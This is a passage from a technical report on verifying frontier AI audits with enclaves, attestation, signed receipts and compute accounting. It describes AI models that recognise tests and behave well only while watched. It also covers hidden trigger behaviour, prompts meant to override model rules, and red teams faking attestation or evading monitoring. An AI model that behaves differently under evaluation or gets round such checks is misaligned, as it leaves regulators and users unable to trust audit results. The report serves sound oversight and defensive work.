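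Despite these gaps, the pilot was a clear improvement on typing the safety prompts into an API, and Google had little to gain from stealing them. Isaac and colleagues see the greatest use in sensitive evaluations, such as those for cybersecurity or by government bodies, but the gaps would matter much more there. An agency with classified questions would be unwise to accept uninspected code on the developer's own cloud.

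### The cost in people's time

Trask and colleagues write that computing is no longer the main obstacle to such evaluations, and that the work is now in legal agreements and code review. They give no hours or costs for this work, so the only public measurement is still from 2024, when people spent about 27 minutes on approval for a toy model, with no lawyers involved.

Demand for audits is about to grow. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. If every audit needs a new contract and a new review of the developer's code, evaluators with small staffs will complete few of them. Reviewing only what has changed since the last audit would help. Trask and colleagues also want to automate the checks and show the result as a simple signal, like a browser's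 padlock. Automation would help with the hashes and certificates, but lawyers would still have to agree on who may see the result.

Who pays for an audit also affects its credibility. AVERI took no payment for the pilot and has a policy of refusing money from frontier AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. The technical account of the pilot is less independent, because half of its thirty authors list Google as an employer and the rest come from the four partner organisations.

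### Access to a model's internals

In all three trials, evaluators sent a model text and graded the text that came back. A model that recognises such a test can behave well until it ends, and the test will then miss how the model behaves otherwise. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to model internals to deal with this, because even a model's written reasoning may not mention that it suspects a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

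Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank, has designed a system to make such access acceptable and presented it at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the system's three parts. An enclave holds the weights and the evaluator's code. A standard interface lets that code obtain certain signals from inside the model, but not the weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four such signals. A controlled exit limits what the evaluator can take away.

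| Signal | What it shows | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The numbers that a chosen layer produces as the model reads a prompt | Looking for signs that the model has recognised a test |
| Steering | How the answer changes when the evaluator adds a chosen pattern to those numbers | Suppressing the recognition and seeing whether the model behaves worse |
| Expert routing | Which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token | Finding a part that becomes active only on a dangerous topic |
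| Input gradients | How strongly each part of the prompt affects the answer | Finding a word that triggers hidden behaviour |

With these signals, an evaluator could look for abilities that a model suppresses during tests, or for hazardous knowledge that a developer claims to have removed. But the same signals can give the weights away. Take a layer that multiplies its input by the small matrix

W = (2, 1 / 0, 3)

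The input (1, 0) produces (2, 0), the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) produces (1, 3), the second column. Someone who sees both inputs and both outputs can work out all of W. A layer that is 4,096 numbers wide requires 4,096 different inputs instead of two, and a few long prompts supply more than that. The evaluator can't choose the layer's inputs directly, but the activations before and after the layer provide the equations to solve for W. Gradients can reveal weights just as well. If a score is 2a + 3b, its gradient with respect to the inputs a and b is (2, 3), which are the weights.

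The quantity of data is a further problem. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, one set of activations for every layer comes to

32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 262 kB per token

A test of 1,000 questions with 500 tokens each would produce about 131 GB of data, more than nine times the size of the model. Developers would not let this data leave their premises, so the evaluator has to analyse it inside the enclave and take away only the findings. One number per question, such as how strongly the model appeared to recognise a test, comes to a few kilobytes.

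Limiting the size of exports limits how much can be stolen, even if the evaluator's code is malicious and hides pieces of the weights in its results. If each audit may export one megabyte, a thief who used the whole allowance every time would need 744,000 audits to copy GLM-5.1 at one byte per parameter. A size limit protects smaller secrets less well. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers regard even the size of the weights or of the serving code as highly sensitive, and either number fits into a few bytes. To protect such secrets, the exit has to restrict the type of result as well as its length, for example by accepting only scores from an agreed list, rounded to two digits.

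Someone also has to control which results leave the enclave. If the developer's staff read every result before releasing it, they will learn something about the test and could withhold results they dislike. If the evaluator's staff control the release, the developer has no protection. The two sides would do better to agree in advance on a program that decides what to release, have the enclave measure it along with everything else, and record each refusal. Pour Demain's paper describes three system layouts that distribute trust differently so that more developers might take part.

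*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready" and says that the part specific to evaluations still needs to be built and tested. The underlying technology is ready for a single server and a hostile cloud operator, but not for an audited company that holds its own machines. Pour Demain has started work on the part specific to evaluations by recording GLM-5.1's activations inside an enclave, and McCann-Sayles and Verma report that it also demonstrated its access controls. Nobody had a reason to steal GLM-5.1's weights, because they are public.

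### How the trials bear on the six claims

The 2024 trial was a practice run and provided no evidence about any model that mattered. The other two evaluations cover different parts of what a regulator needs.

| Claim | Attestable Audits | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Right weights | A signed hash of the converted model | Google's word |
| Right test | A signed hash of the questions and code | AVERI supplied the prompts and controlled them throughout |
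| Unaltered run | Published start-up software, on Amazon's hardware | Attested software, some of which AVERI could not inspect |
| Honest result | A score in a public log, once the signature covers it | AVERI graded the answers and published no score |
| Same model in service | Part of the design | Outside the pilot's scope |
| Nothing left out | Outside the design's scope | Outside the pilot's scope |

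A combination of the two would be stronger than either, and there is no obvious technical barrier to building it. It would use a GPU and have both sides approve the code, as in the pilot, and add the Cambridge system's signed hashes and public log.

Even that combination would have shown only that the system works when everyone cooperates. All the participants in these trials were volunteers who shared an interest in success. None of the published accounts describes an attempt to load the wrong model, present an old report, insert a hidden instruction or read the other side's data. A run in which nobody cheats gives the same result whether or not the safeguards work. The audit of WhatsApp's service, which found that the main program started even after a check had failed, shows how easily such a fault can go unnoticed.

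The trials also did not establish whether the tests measure safety. AILuminate's prompts check how a model responds to requests for harmful content. A model could pass by refusing anything that mentions chemistry, yet still help an attacker who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. Secrecy makes this harder to judge, because readers of AVERI's findings could not examine and criticise the prompts as they could with a public benchmark. They would have to trust AVERI and MLCommons that the prompts were good. A regulator could have a second group of experts review the secret prompts under the same restrictions, but this would reduce secrecy somewhat and add procedural work.

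Keeping a benchmark's questions hidden from the developer lets the evaluator reuse them on the next model and compare the two models on the same test. The evaluator loses this benefit for any prompts it quotes in a report to the developer, for example to help the developer fix the model's failures.

### Readiness of confidential evaluation

Trask and colleagues name clusters of H100s and B200s as their next milestone, so the rating for a double-blind test on several GPUs may be the first to rise.

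| Component | Adversary | Readiness | Scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind test of a model's answers | Dishonest employees and accidental leaks, between partners who cooperate | Shown in a pilot | One small proprietary model on one H100 |
| Double-blind test of a model's answers | Owner that hosts the test and supplies code nobody else has inspected | Not yet shown | Any scale; nobody has reported trying to cheat |
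| Double-blind test of a proprietary model on several GPUs | Any | Not yet shown | The hardware supports eight GPUs in one server |
| Signed test score in a public log | Owner, with Amazon as the host | Shown only in research | 8 billion parameters at four bits each; public model and questions |
| Reading a model's internals inside an enclave | Operator, using software only | Shown only in research | A 744-billion-parameter model with public weights, on eight H200s |
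| Limits on exports that prevent an evaluator from copying the weights | Evaluator | Not yet shown | A design exists; nobody has published an attempt to defeat it |

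## Linking the audited model to the service in use

Even if an evaluator tests model M on a sealed server and publishes an honest score, users of the developer's app can't tell whether it runs M. The developer might have deployed a more permissive version or updated M since the test. To connect the two, somebody has to compare the hash from the audit with a hash from the server that handles the public's requests.

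### From the audited hash to a single answer

The comparison would take four steps.

1. During the audit, the enclave hashes the weights as loaded and the safeguards around them, meaning the default system prompt, the filters and their settings. The regulator publishes these hashes with the result.
2. When a public server starts, its loader hashes its own weights and safeguards by the same procedure. The server puts the hashes in its attestation report, together with the public half of a new key.
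3. After the usual attestation checks, the user's app compares the hashes with the published ones. If they match, it sends the encrypted prompt. If they differ, it refuses to connect.
4. The enclave returns the answer with a signed receipt:

Receipt = Sign_e( H(r, prompt), H(answer), H(weights), H(safeguards), time, n )

Here e is the private half of the key from step 2, n is the app's nonce, and r is a secret random number, as in a commitment. The chip certifies the key once per session, so it doesn't have to sign every answer. A user who received dangerous instructions could take the receipt to a regulator, who could determine which model and filters produced them. Without the receipt, the developer could reply that the answer came from an older version, or that the user made it up.

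The receipt also has to record any changes made to the prompt before it reaches the model. In Bicakci's design for grant applications, the system hashes each document as submitted and again after cleaning it, so an appeal board can detect whether part of an application never reached the model. A chat service that shortens long conversations would need to hash them before and after shortening.

Commercial services already sign some of their output so that they can recognise it when a customer's software sends it back. Anthropic's API signs the model's reasoning for this purpose, and Google's does something similar for Gemini 3. Because the companies hold the signing keys, these signatures are no better evidence of which model ran than the companies' own statements. Ansari's *Beyond Training* surveyed four large vendors and found none that issues a certificate tying an answer to its input,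 weights and enclave. Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a standard for signing each output, but it is an individual submission to the IETF that expires on 2 October 2026.

A regulator that runs the comparison itself has to look like any other customer. If the developer can recognise the regulator's requests, it can send those to the approved model and everyone else's to a different one. If 1% of requests go to the wrong model, about 300 disguised checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one misrouted request, by the same formula as for sampled recomputation. Automatic checks in every user's app would be stronger, because the developer couldn't deceive any group of users without risking detection.

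### Why a simple match breaks

Any change to the safeguards changes their hash, so the app in step 3 can't distinguish a corrected typo in the default system prompt from the removal of every filter.

The number of legitimate combinations also grows quickly. Three versions of a model, in two number formats, on four server layouts and with ten default system prompts, give 3 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 240 combinations. The developer could shorten the list to 34 hashes by publishing 24 for the loaded weights and, separately, 10 for the prompts. But an app that accepts any listed weights with any listed prompt will also accept pairings that nobody tested.

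Many services put several models behind one product name, with a router that sends easy requests to a smaller model. An audit of the large model then covers only some of the answers. The receipt partly solves this problem by identifying the model that produced each answer, provided that each model behind the router has been audited separately.

Tools are harder to verify. A model with web search may be able to do things that the same weights could not do in a closed test. The developer can hash the search program, but the web pages it returns change every day. A receipt could record which tools the model used and a hash of what they returned. That would help an investigator afterwards, but the app would have no known hash to check against beforehand.

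Business customers who reach a model through an API usually write their own system prompts, and no evaluator can test them all. A practical approach is to count the developer's own prompt and filters as safeguards and treat the customer's text as part of the input. The audit then has to include customer prompts designed to override the model's rules. If a customer fine-tunes the model, the original audit no longer applies because, as Ansari notes, fine-tuning changes the weights and can disable the safeguards.

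### What a rule for re-auditing would have to settle

If every new hash required a new audit, developers would stop making small improvements, or regulators would stop enforcing the rule. The Code of Practice's test is whether a change materially alters the model's capabilities. This is a sensible principle, but an app can't determine that from a hash. A workable rule would have to sort changes into types.

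| Change | What differs | What the rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Weights | A full audit before release |
| New number format or server layout | Weights as loaded | Evidence of their origin, and a short rerun to compare behaviour |
| New filter or default system prompt | Safeguards | A rerun of the tests on refusals |
| New tool | Safeguards, and what the model can do | Tests of dangerous abilities with the tool switched on |
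| Security patch to the surrounding software | Software measurement | Code review and a log entry, but no new safety test |

Someone other than the developer has to decide which row a change belongs in, or at least be able to overrule the developer, because the developer will be tempted to call every change a patch.

The rule also has to specify which earlier version each update is compared with. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests at its audit, and the rule allows any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point. After ten updates the rate could be 93%, with every update inside the limit. Comparing each version with the last fully audited version, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would detect this decline.

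Urgent patches need an exception, because the Code's usual 20 business days for outside evaluation are too long when an attack is already under way. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes such a case at NEAR AI, a company that sells attested access to AI models. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker exploited flaws in the company's serving software to run malicious code. A rule could let the developer patch first and justify the change within a few days, provided the log records exactly when the new software went into service. The rule should also require apps to reject the old version, whose hash would otherwise stay on the approved list.

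### The Weight Custody Manifest

A rule is easier to enforce if servers can apply it automatically. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification that automates some of this enforcement. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The weights stay encrypted until those machines prove that they meet the developer's conditions.

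The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. A key-release service, the broker, attests the customer's server and releases the decryption key only if the server's measurement is on the list. This permission expires, and a server that fails to renew it on time must stop serving and wipe its key, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique. A regulator could find this useful because an approval that expires by default puts the burden of re-auditing on the developer.

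The design is further along than the evidence for it. When Siddique ran the public example, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one. But the example is ordinary software with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and it involves no enclave or model. The specification's test suite passes all 91 checks under similar conditions, but it skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence, though it comes from the vendor. Pogorelec also points out that the broker could not distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key.

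The manifest protects a developer from its customer, but an audit has to protect the regulator from the developer. An audited developer already has the unencrypted weights and can run them anywhere without going through a broker. A regulator could therefore use the manifest format to record which software it has approved, but could not use it to stop the developer from running an unapproved version.

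### Attested services already on the market

Apple, Meta and Google all send some of their users' AI requests to enclaves in data centres. Apple's Private Cloud Compute came first, in 2024. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes all three systems as attempts to keep data from the provider itself. In its description of the design, Apple promised to publish the software images of every production release for researchers and to record their measurements in a transparency log. The user's device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in that log.

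| Service | What an outsider can check | What still rests on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Published software images, and their entries in a log | Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD's certificates, and the launch measurement against a log that Cloudflare keeps | At their last published review, outsiders could not rebuild the software from source; Meta chooses who may examine the weights |
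| Google Private AI Compute | Published hashes of programs | When outside reviewers examined it in 2025, only Google and auditors with internal access could match the hashes to the running service |

These services are good evidence that attestation can run behind an ordinary consumer product without users noticing. But the companies built them to prove privacy, so a successful check shows that listed software is handling the message, not how the model performed in a safety test. Adding the audited model's hash to the values the device compares would be a modest software change, but a developer would have to want it or a regulator would have to require it.

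In November 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI companies, disconnected a smaller provider, Phala, after an outside experiment exposed a breach or misuse of customers' data. Phala sells only attested inference, but Miller reports that the breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. Miller believes the enclave should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly. The safeguard therefore also depends on the client refusing to send anything without a valid attestation report, so a regulator should test the client as well as the server.

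Published evidence also gives little assurance until someone competent reviews it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of these companies' software, a 2025 audit of a component that several of them share. Volunteers do most of the checking. One group reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July and flagged part of the weakness months before the attack, but missed the rest. Four volunteer reviews of Venice, a reseller of private inference, including one by Miller, missed a flaw that could have let an insider read customers' answers.

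### Whether the main commercial APIs attest

Ansari surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and found that none offered attestation through its model API. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but a customer who calls a model through their APIs gets no attestation report. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists, and estimates that vendors could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years.

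The survey appeared on 10 September 2026 but relies on vendor documents from 22 May, so it predates OpenAI's test of Private Inference, which began on 25 November with a small group of business customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), the feature processes prompts in attested enclaves that OpenAI's own engineers should be unable to see into. OpenAI lists it as an alpha version and has given no date for general release. It has not published a price either, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026). The same article describes Anthropic's alternative, which keeps stored data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. This protects the data but doesn't attest which model is running.

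OpenAI pairs Private Inference with an automated safety review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer receives the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only their category and severity. The safeguards hash would have to cover the review program, because otherwise a service could keep the audited weights but weaken the review without detection.

Two services outside the survey come closer to what a regulator needs. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure because he considered it largely a repackaging of OpenAI's models, but Bicakci describes an Azure service for confidential inference whose public policy names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Cohere, a Canadian developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company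 plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data.

As of early December 2026, the four large vendors had one limited test between them and no publicly known product that was generally available. The evidence on Anthropic, Google and Amazon is six months old, and their positions may have changed since, as OpenAI's did.

### Undeclared computation

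Everything so far concerns machines that the developer has chosen to show. Attestation reveals nothing about undeclared work beside them or elsewhere.

The amount that could go missing is easy to estimate. If a data centre has N processors, each doing s operations a second, and the operator leaves a share f of them undeclared, a hidden job of C operations takes

time = C / (N × f × s)

In the data centre described at the start, which has 10,000 GPUs each capable of 10^15 operations a second, the undeclared 1% would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the proposed treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations. This assumes the chips always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate for training, they would take 289 days.

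| GPUs in the data centre | Undeclared share | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 116 days | 3.2 years |

The lower half of the table applies to the largest developers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the hardware behind a frontier model. At that size, an accounting method with a 1% error could miss a run that crosses the treaty threshold in under two weeks.

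### Checks on a whole data centre

The obvious first step is to count the chips. A handful of companies make them, and cloud providers already record how many of each type a customer uses, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable today, but each provider's records cover only its own chips, and none cover machines that a developer owns. O'Gara and colleagues also cite evidence of large-scale diversion of chips to countries under US export controls, and propose that chips report their own location. Even a perfect inventory would only establish that the chips are there, so the 1% in the sum could consist entirely of listed chips running undeclared work.

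Power meters show whether chips are busy. Training the open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. A steady load like that is easy to see if little else is running, but it would be much harder to see inside a large data centre. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100 hidden ones would add about 70 kW, or 1%, to a load of 7 MW, and public demand for a chatbot can easily vary by more than that from hour to hour. If the operator has declared the 100 chips as busy with approved work, the total won't look wrong. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would raise false alarms.

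Software can also try to classify jobs by combining data on power, network traffic and processor activity. In tests on ten types of AI model, such classifiers recognised training with 95% accuracy. Because hidden training runs are rare, most flags can still be false at that accuracy. For example, if 100 of 10,000 jobs are hidden training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hidden and honest jobs, it finds 95 of the hidden runs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest jobs. About five in six flags are then false. The tests also took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically measured accuracy against an operator who disguises training as something else.

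Limiting the network may be more promising than measuring it. Training across many servers needs fast links between them, while servers that each hold a full copy of a model can run inference without such links. An inspector could require declared inference servers to have only slow connections between them, and then check the cables. O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing a limit in hardware, using encrypted links that let chips communicate only within an approved group. Training methods that need less communication would weaken both approaches.

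Random challenges test what a chip holds in its memory. The auditor picks a GPU without warning and asks for a quick calculation that requires the declared weights. If the weights aren't in the GPU's memory, it must load them first. Moving 80 GB at 50 GB a second takes 1.6 seconds, so a deadline of a fraction of a second would expose the swap. Gloria Z presents this as a way to detect unreported work, but it can miss a second model if there is enough memory to hold both. The eight-GPU H200 server described earlier has 384 GB left after loading GLM-5.1 at one byte per parameter, which is enough for a second, smaller model.

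A meter inside the chip would be the most direct check. The H100 already counts its own operations, but those counters were designed to find faults, and software with firmware access can reach them. They can also leak secrets about the work they count. Tamper-resistant designs exist on paper, and one would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If chip makers began now, such meters would be common between about 2032 and 2034.

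Gloria Z argues for using several of these checks together because a cheat would have to keep the power readings, network traffic, chip count and challenge replies consistent with one false story. The argument is sound, but no one has yet measured the error rates that would show how much each check adds.

### When completeness matters

A regulator checking one product can mostly do without these measures. It needs to know whether the product's users get the audited model, and their apps can enforce that by refusing to connect to any server without the right hashes. A hidden training run elsewhere in the building would not change the result. The regulator does need this check to cover every route into the product, including the website, older versions of the app and resellers.

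A regulator enforcing a limit on training can't avoid the problem, because the breach it is looking for is undeclared computation. The difficulty depends on the limit. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, which 100 hidden GPUs would need more than three years to reach. A treaty with a limit of 10^24, between governments that distrust each other, would need far tighter accounting across every large data centre in the countries that signed it.

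Models that a developer uses only in-house fall between these cases. Ansari notes that the AI Act covers such models, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply to individual requests. These models have no outside users to check receipts, so the regulator would need reports from every machine able to run the model and a way to confirm that the list of machines is complete.

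### Readiness of the link and of completeness checks

The rating for commercial APIs could rise within months if OpenAI opens Private Inference to all business customers. The completeness ratings depend on experiments that no one has run yet and, in one case, on new chips.

| Component | Adversary | Readiness | Scale and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested private inference in consumer products | Operator, including a dishonest employee | In production use | Apple, Meta and Google; proves privacy, not audit status |
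| Attestation through one of the four large model APIs | Operator, using software only | Shown in a pilot | OpenAI, with a small group of business customers |
| Signed receipt for each answer | Operator, using software only | Shown only in research | None of the four large vendors issues one |
| Public service matched to an audited model's hash | Owner | Not yet shown | Frontier models; also needs a rule for updates |
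| Key release tied to a list of approved software | Customer who holds a developer's encrypted weights | Shown only in research | OPAQUE's own hardware runs; the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence |
| Usage records kept by cloud providers | Customer of a cooperative provider | In production use | One provider at a time; excludes privately owned machines |
| Detecting training from power and activity data | Operator who makes no attempt to hide it | Shown only in research | Ten types of model; no tests against evasion |
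| Full account of the computation in a data centre | Owner | Not yet shown | Must be accurate to well under 1% at the largest sites |
| Tamper-resistant meters on AI chips | Owner, or a state | Not yet shown | Needs new chips, probably not widespread before 2032 |

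## Testing the whole system before a regulator relies on it

The enclave, the attestation report, the software log and the signed receipt can each work correctly while the whole system gives a false answer. In WhatsApp's service, one program detected that a file didn't match the log, but the main program started anyway. In the attested connections that Sardar's group studied, the client checked a genuine report and opened a properly encrypted connection, but the report could come from one machine and the connection could go to another, a flaw that testing either part alone would have missed.

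*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, calls this problem "safe components, unsafe assembly". It also describes configuration drift, in which a developer keeps the same weights but relaxes a filter, adds a tool or sends some users to a different model. The earlier test result is still accurate for the configuration tested but no longer describes the service.

By a rough count, a full system has at least eight parts to test: the processor, the GPU, the model loader, the build process, the log, the verifier, the key-release service and the user's app. Eight parts make 28 pairs, and when two parts exchange data, each relies on something the other should already have checked. If each part handled 99% of faults correctly and they failed independently, all eight would work together about 92% of the time, not counting faults in the connections between them.

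### A programme in six stages

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard even for giving outside evaluators access to a frontier model, so a regulator would have to assemble its own test programme. Parts of the programme below come from published proposals, and the rest is inferred from faults that auditors and researchers have found.

| Stage | Taken from published sources | Inferred from the evidence |
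|---|---|---|
| 1. Written claim | Structured safety arguments; claims that outsiders can try to disprove | The wording of the claim and the adversary |
| 2. Component certificates | The certification schemes themselves | How much weight each certificate deserves in an audit |
| 3. Deliberate faults | Trail of Bits' advice to test with bad inputs | The list of faults and the number of trials |
| 4. Red team (hired attackers) | Brundage's proposal to attack the verification tools | Giving the team the audited company's physical access |
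| 5. Production trial | Brundage's call for pilots at leading companies | The size, length and mix of vendors |
| 6. Drills and retesting | Re-examination after major changes; agreed incident procedures | The drills themselves |

The cheap stages come first, so that a system with an obvious fault doesn't use up months of a red team's time.

### Stage 1: the claim and the adversary

The test needs a specific claim, such as that every answer users received through product P between 1 March and 31 May came from weights with hash H and safeguards with hash S. "Our service is attested" is too vague to test. A testable claim must also specify an adversary, such as the developer itself, with possession of the public servers, ten skilled staff, €1 million and six months to prepare.

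An assurance case is an argument that connects such a claim to the evidence for it. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a record or a stated assumption. In this example, one smaller claim is that every route into the product refuses servers with unlisted hashes, which fault trials can check. Another is that the hash describes the weights as loaded, which needs a code review. A third is that the developer can't forge a report on servers it holds. No evidence supports this third claim, because TEE.fail forged such reports. The argument therefore fails before anyone pays for a test, and the developer must either move the servers or make a weaker claim.

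An internet draft by Laurie (2026), in *TMIF*, proposes a standard way for providers to publish privacy and security claims so that outside evaluators can look for counterexamples. The draft is due to expire on 5 December 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* says each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For an attested service, those conditions would include the firmware version, the filters and the list of approved software.

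### Stage 2: what certificates cover

FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. It has four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible signs, and Levels 3 and 4 require stronger physical protection.

NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS Level 2 certificate, number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA get the certificate. A module from NVIDIA's newer Vera line entered the government's queue in August 2026 and was still under review about eleven weeks later, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

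NIST's *IUT List*, which names modules in laboratory testing, had 226 entries on 28 November 2026. They include two components of Amazon's Nitro system and several Intel modules, but none named after SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. Relevant certificates may still exist, because modules leave the list as they advance and vendors choose the names. An entry shows only that the vendor has a contract with a laboratory and that the laboratory has the module. One of the Nitro components had been on the list for over 14 months.

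A certificate for the H100 doesn't cover the Intel or AMD processor beside it, the program that loads the model, or the step that combines the two chips' reports. Even a flawless GPU certificate would not have stopped the TEE.fail attack, because the attack relied on a key from the Intel processor.

Common Criteria is broader. Each evaluation starts from a "security target", a document listing the threats that the product should resist. The EU's version, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and has two levels. "Substantial" assumes attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" assumes attackers with significant ones. If one of the enclave platforms that ANSSI found uncertified obtains a certificate, a regulator will need to read the security target before relying on the certificate, because the vendor can exclude physical attacks there, as it does in its own documentation.

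Security patches make any certificate harder to use because they replace the firmware it covers. In February, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in the TDX module and released new firmware. Six months later, it disclosed more high-severity flaws and announced another update (Intel, 2026). By mid-August, a certificate for January's firmware would have been two updates out of date. If a regulator has to choose, it should prefer patched firmware without a certificate to certified firmware with a known flaw. EUCC somewhat reduces this conflict between patching and certification by letting a laboratory evaluate the vendor's patching procedure in advance.

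Card payments are a closer model than ordinary computer security, because a payment terminal sits in a shop whose owner might be dishonest. The card industry requires independent laboratories to physically attack each design before approving it, and the approvals expire. A terminal must also erase its keys when someone opens the casing. The servers that TEE.fail and DDRop defeated had no comparable defence. This defence would be difficult to copy, because a terminal protects a few keys in a sealed box, while a server has large memory modules that technicians need to replace.

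### Stage 3: trials with deliberate faults

The testers now assemble the system and break it on purpose, one fault at a time.

| Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Weights from a closely related model | The evaluator's questions stay locked, and the enclave signs no result |
| A test with one question removed | The test's hash doesn't match, and the enclave signs no result |
| A genuine report from the day before | The verifier rejects the old nonce |
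| Firmware one patch behind | The verifier rejects it, whatever version the firmware reports |
| Software missing from the log | The user's app refuses to connect |
| A GPU report from another server | The combined check fails |
| A second, undeclared attempt at the test | The final record shows both attempts |
| A verifier that doesn't answer | Nothing proceeds |

Someone other than the developer should insert the faults and mix the faulty runs at random with honest ones, so that the operators can't tell them apart. The honest runs also show how often the system rejects correct work. The testers can use an open model and invented questions, so that a failed trial exposes nothing valuable. They should judge each trial by what the system does, so an error message doesn't count as a pass if the system still releases the questions.

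Suppose the system misses a share m of faults. It will catch n faults in a row with probability (1 − m)^n. The largest m that would still give a 5% chance of a perfect run is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after n trials without a miss.

| Trials, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the system misses one fault, the testers should repair the cause and start again. If they instead counted the miss and continued, they would need 473 trials with no second miss to reach the 1% bound, and the cause of the miss would remain.

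The bound also depends on how the testers choose the trials. If they spread 299 trials over the eight kinds of fault in the table, each kind gets about 37, and the bound for any one kind is nearly 8%. Testing each kind 299 times takes 2,392 trials, which at 20 minutes each is 33 days on one server or a little over three days on ten. Software usually responds to an identical fault in an identical way, so 299 trials with copies of one altered file amount to roughly a single trial. The testers therefore need to change different weights, at different times, on different machines.

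Even many varied trials can't show how often a new kind of attack would succeed. The formula assumes that future faults resemble the ones in the trials, but an attacker will look for one that doesn't. Before researchers developed TEE.fail, a laboratory could have run 10,000 trials with wrong models, old reports and outdated firmware, caught them all, and calculated a miss rate below 0.03%. A report forged with an extracted key would still have passed every time, because its signature would have been valid.

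### Stage 4: independent attackers

Finding new attacks takes people who are free to invent them. In 2025, security researchers from Google and Intel spent five months examining version 1.5 of TDX. They found five vulnerabilities, according to CRN's *Intel*, and the worst would have let an untrusted operator defeat TDX's protection completely. Intel has fixed them. Google had reviewed TDX before, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026). The new review concentrated on later additions, notably a feature that moves a running virtual machine between servers. A regulator therefore can't assume that a red team's results for one version apply to the next.

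That review was thorough, but it addressed the commercial adversary. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, by Intel's Valamehr (2026), describes TDX's goal as protecting workloads even against compromised hypervisors and malicious insiders. In an audit, the red team should have whatever the audited company has. If the company holds the servers, the team needs identical servers, control of the host's software, and months of unsupervised access to the hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that such a team try to fake an attestation, get around the monitoring, or run a hidden system beside the declared one.

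The team should begin with published attacks such as TEE.fail. If that attack works on the servers being tested, the regulator learns with little effort that the claim is too strong. If a neutral host holds the servers, the team should also test the custody, for instance by trying to get a tampered server through the delivery checks or to replace a part during a repair visit.

A red team's failure to break in does not prove that the system is secure. Its report should list what the team tried, how many people worked on it and for how long, so that the regulator can compare this effort with the effort the written claim assumes of an adversary.

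Certificates can't replace this stage, as the history of voting machines shows. In 2007, California commissioned university researchers to attack three certified voting systems, and they defeated the security of all three. The state withdrew its approval and restored it only under new conditions. Many American states have since adopted paper ballots, and officials check a random sample by hand to detect a wrong result even if the software is compromised. In an AI audit, rerunning the safety test on a separate machine would provide the same kind of check.

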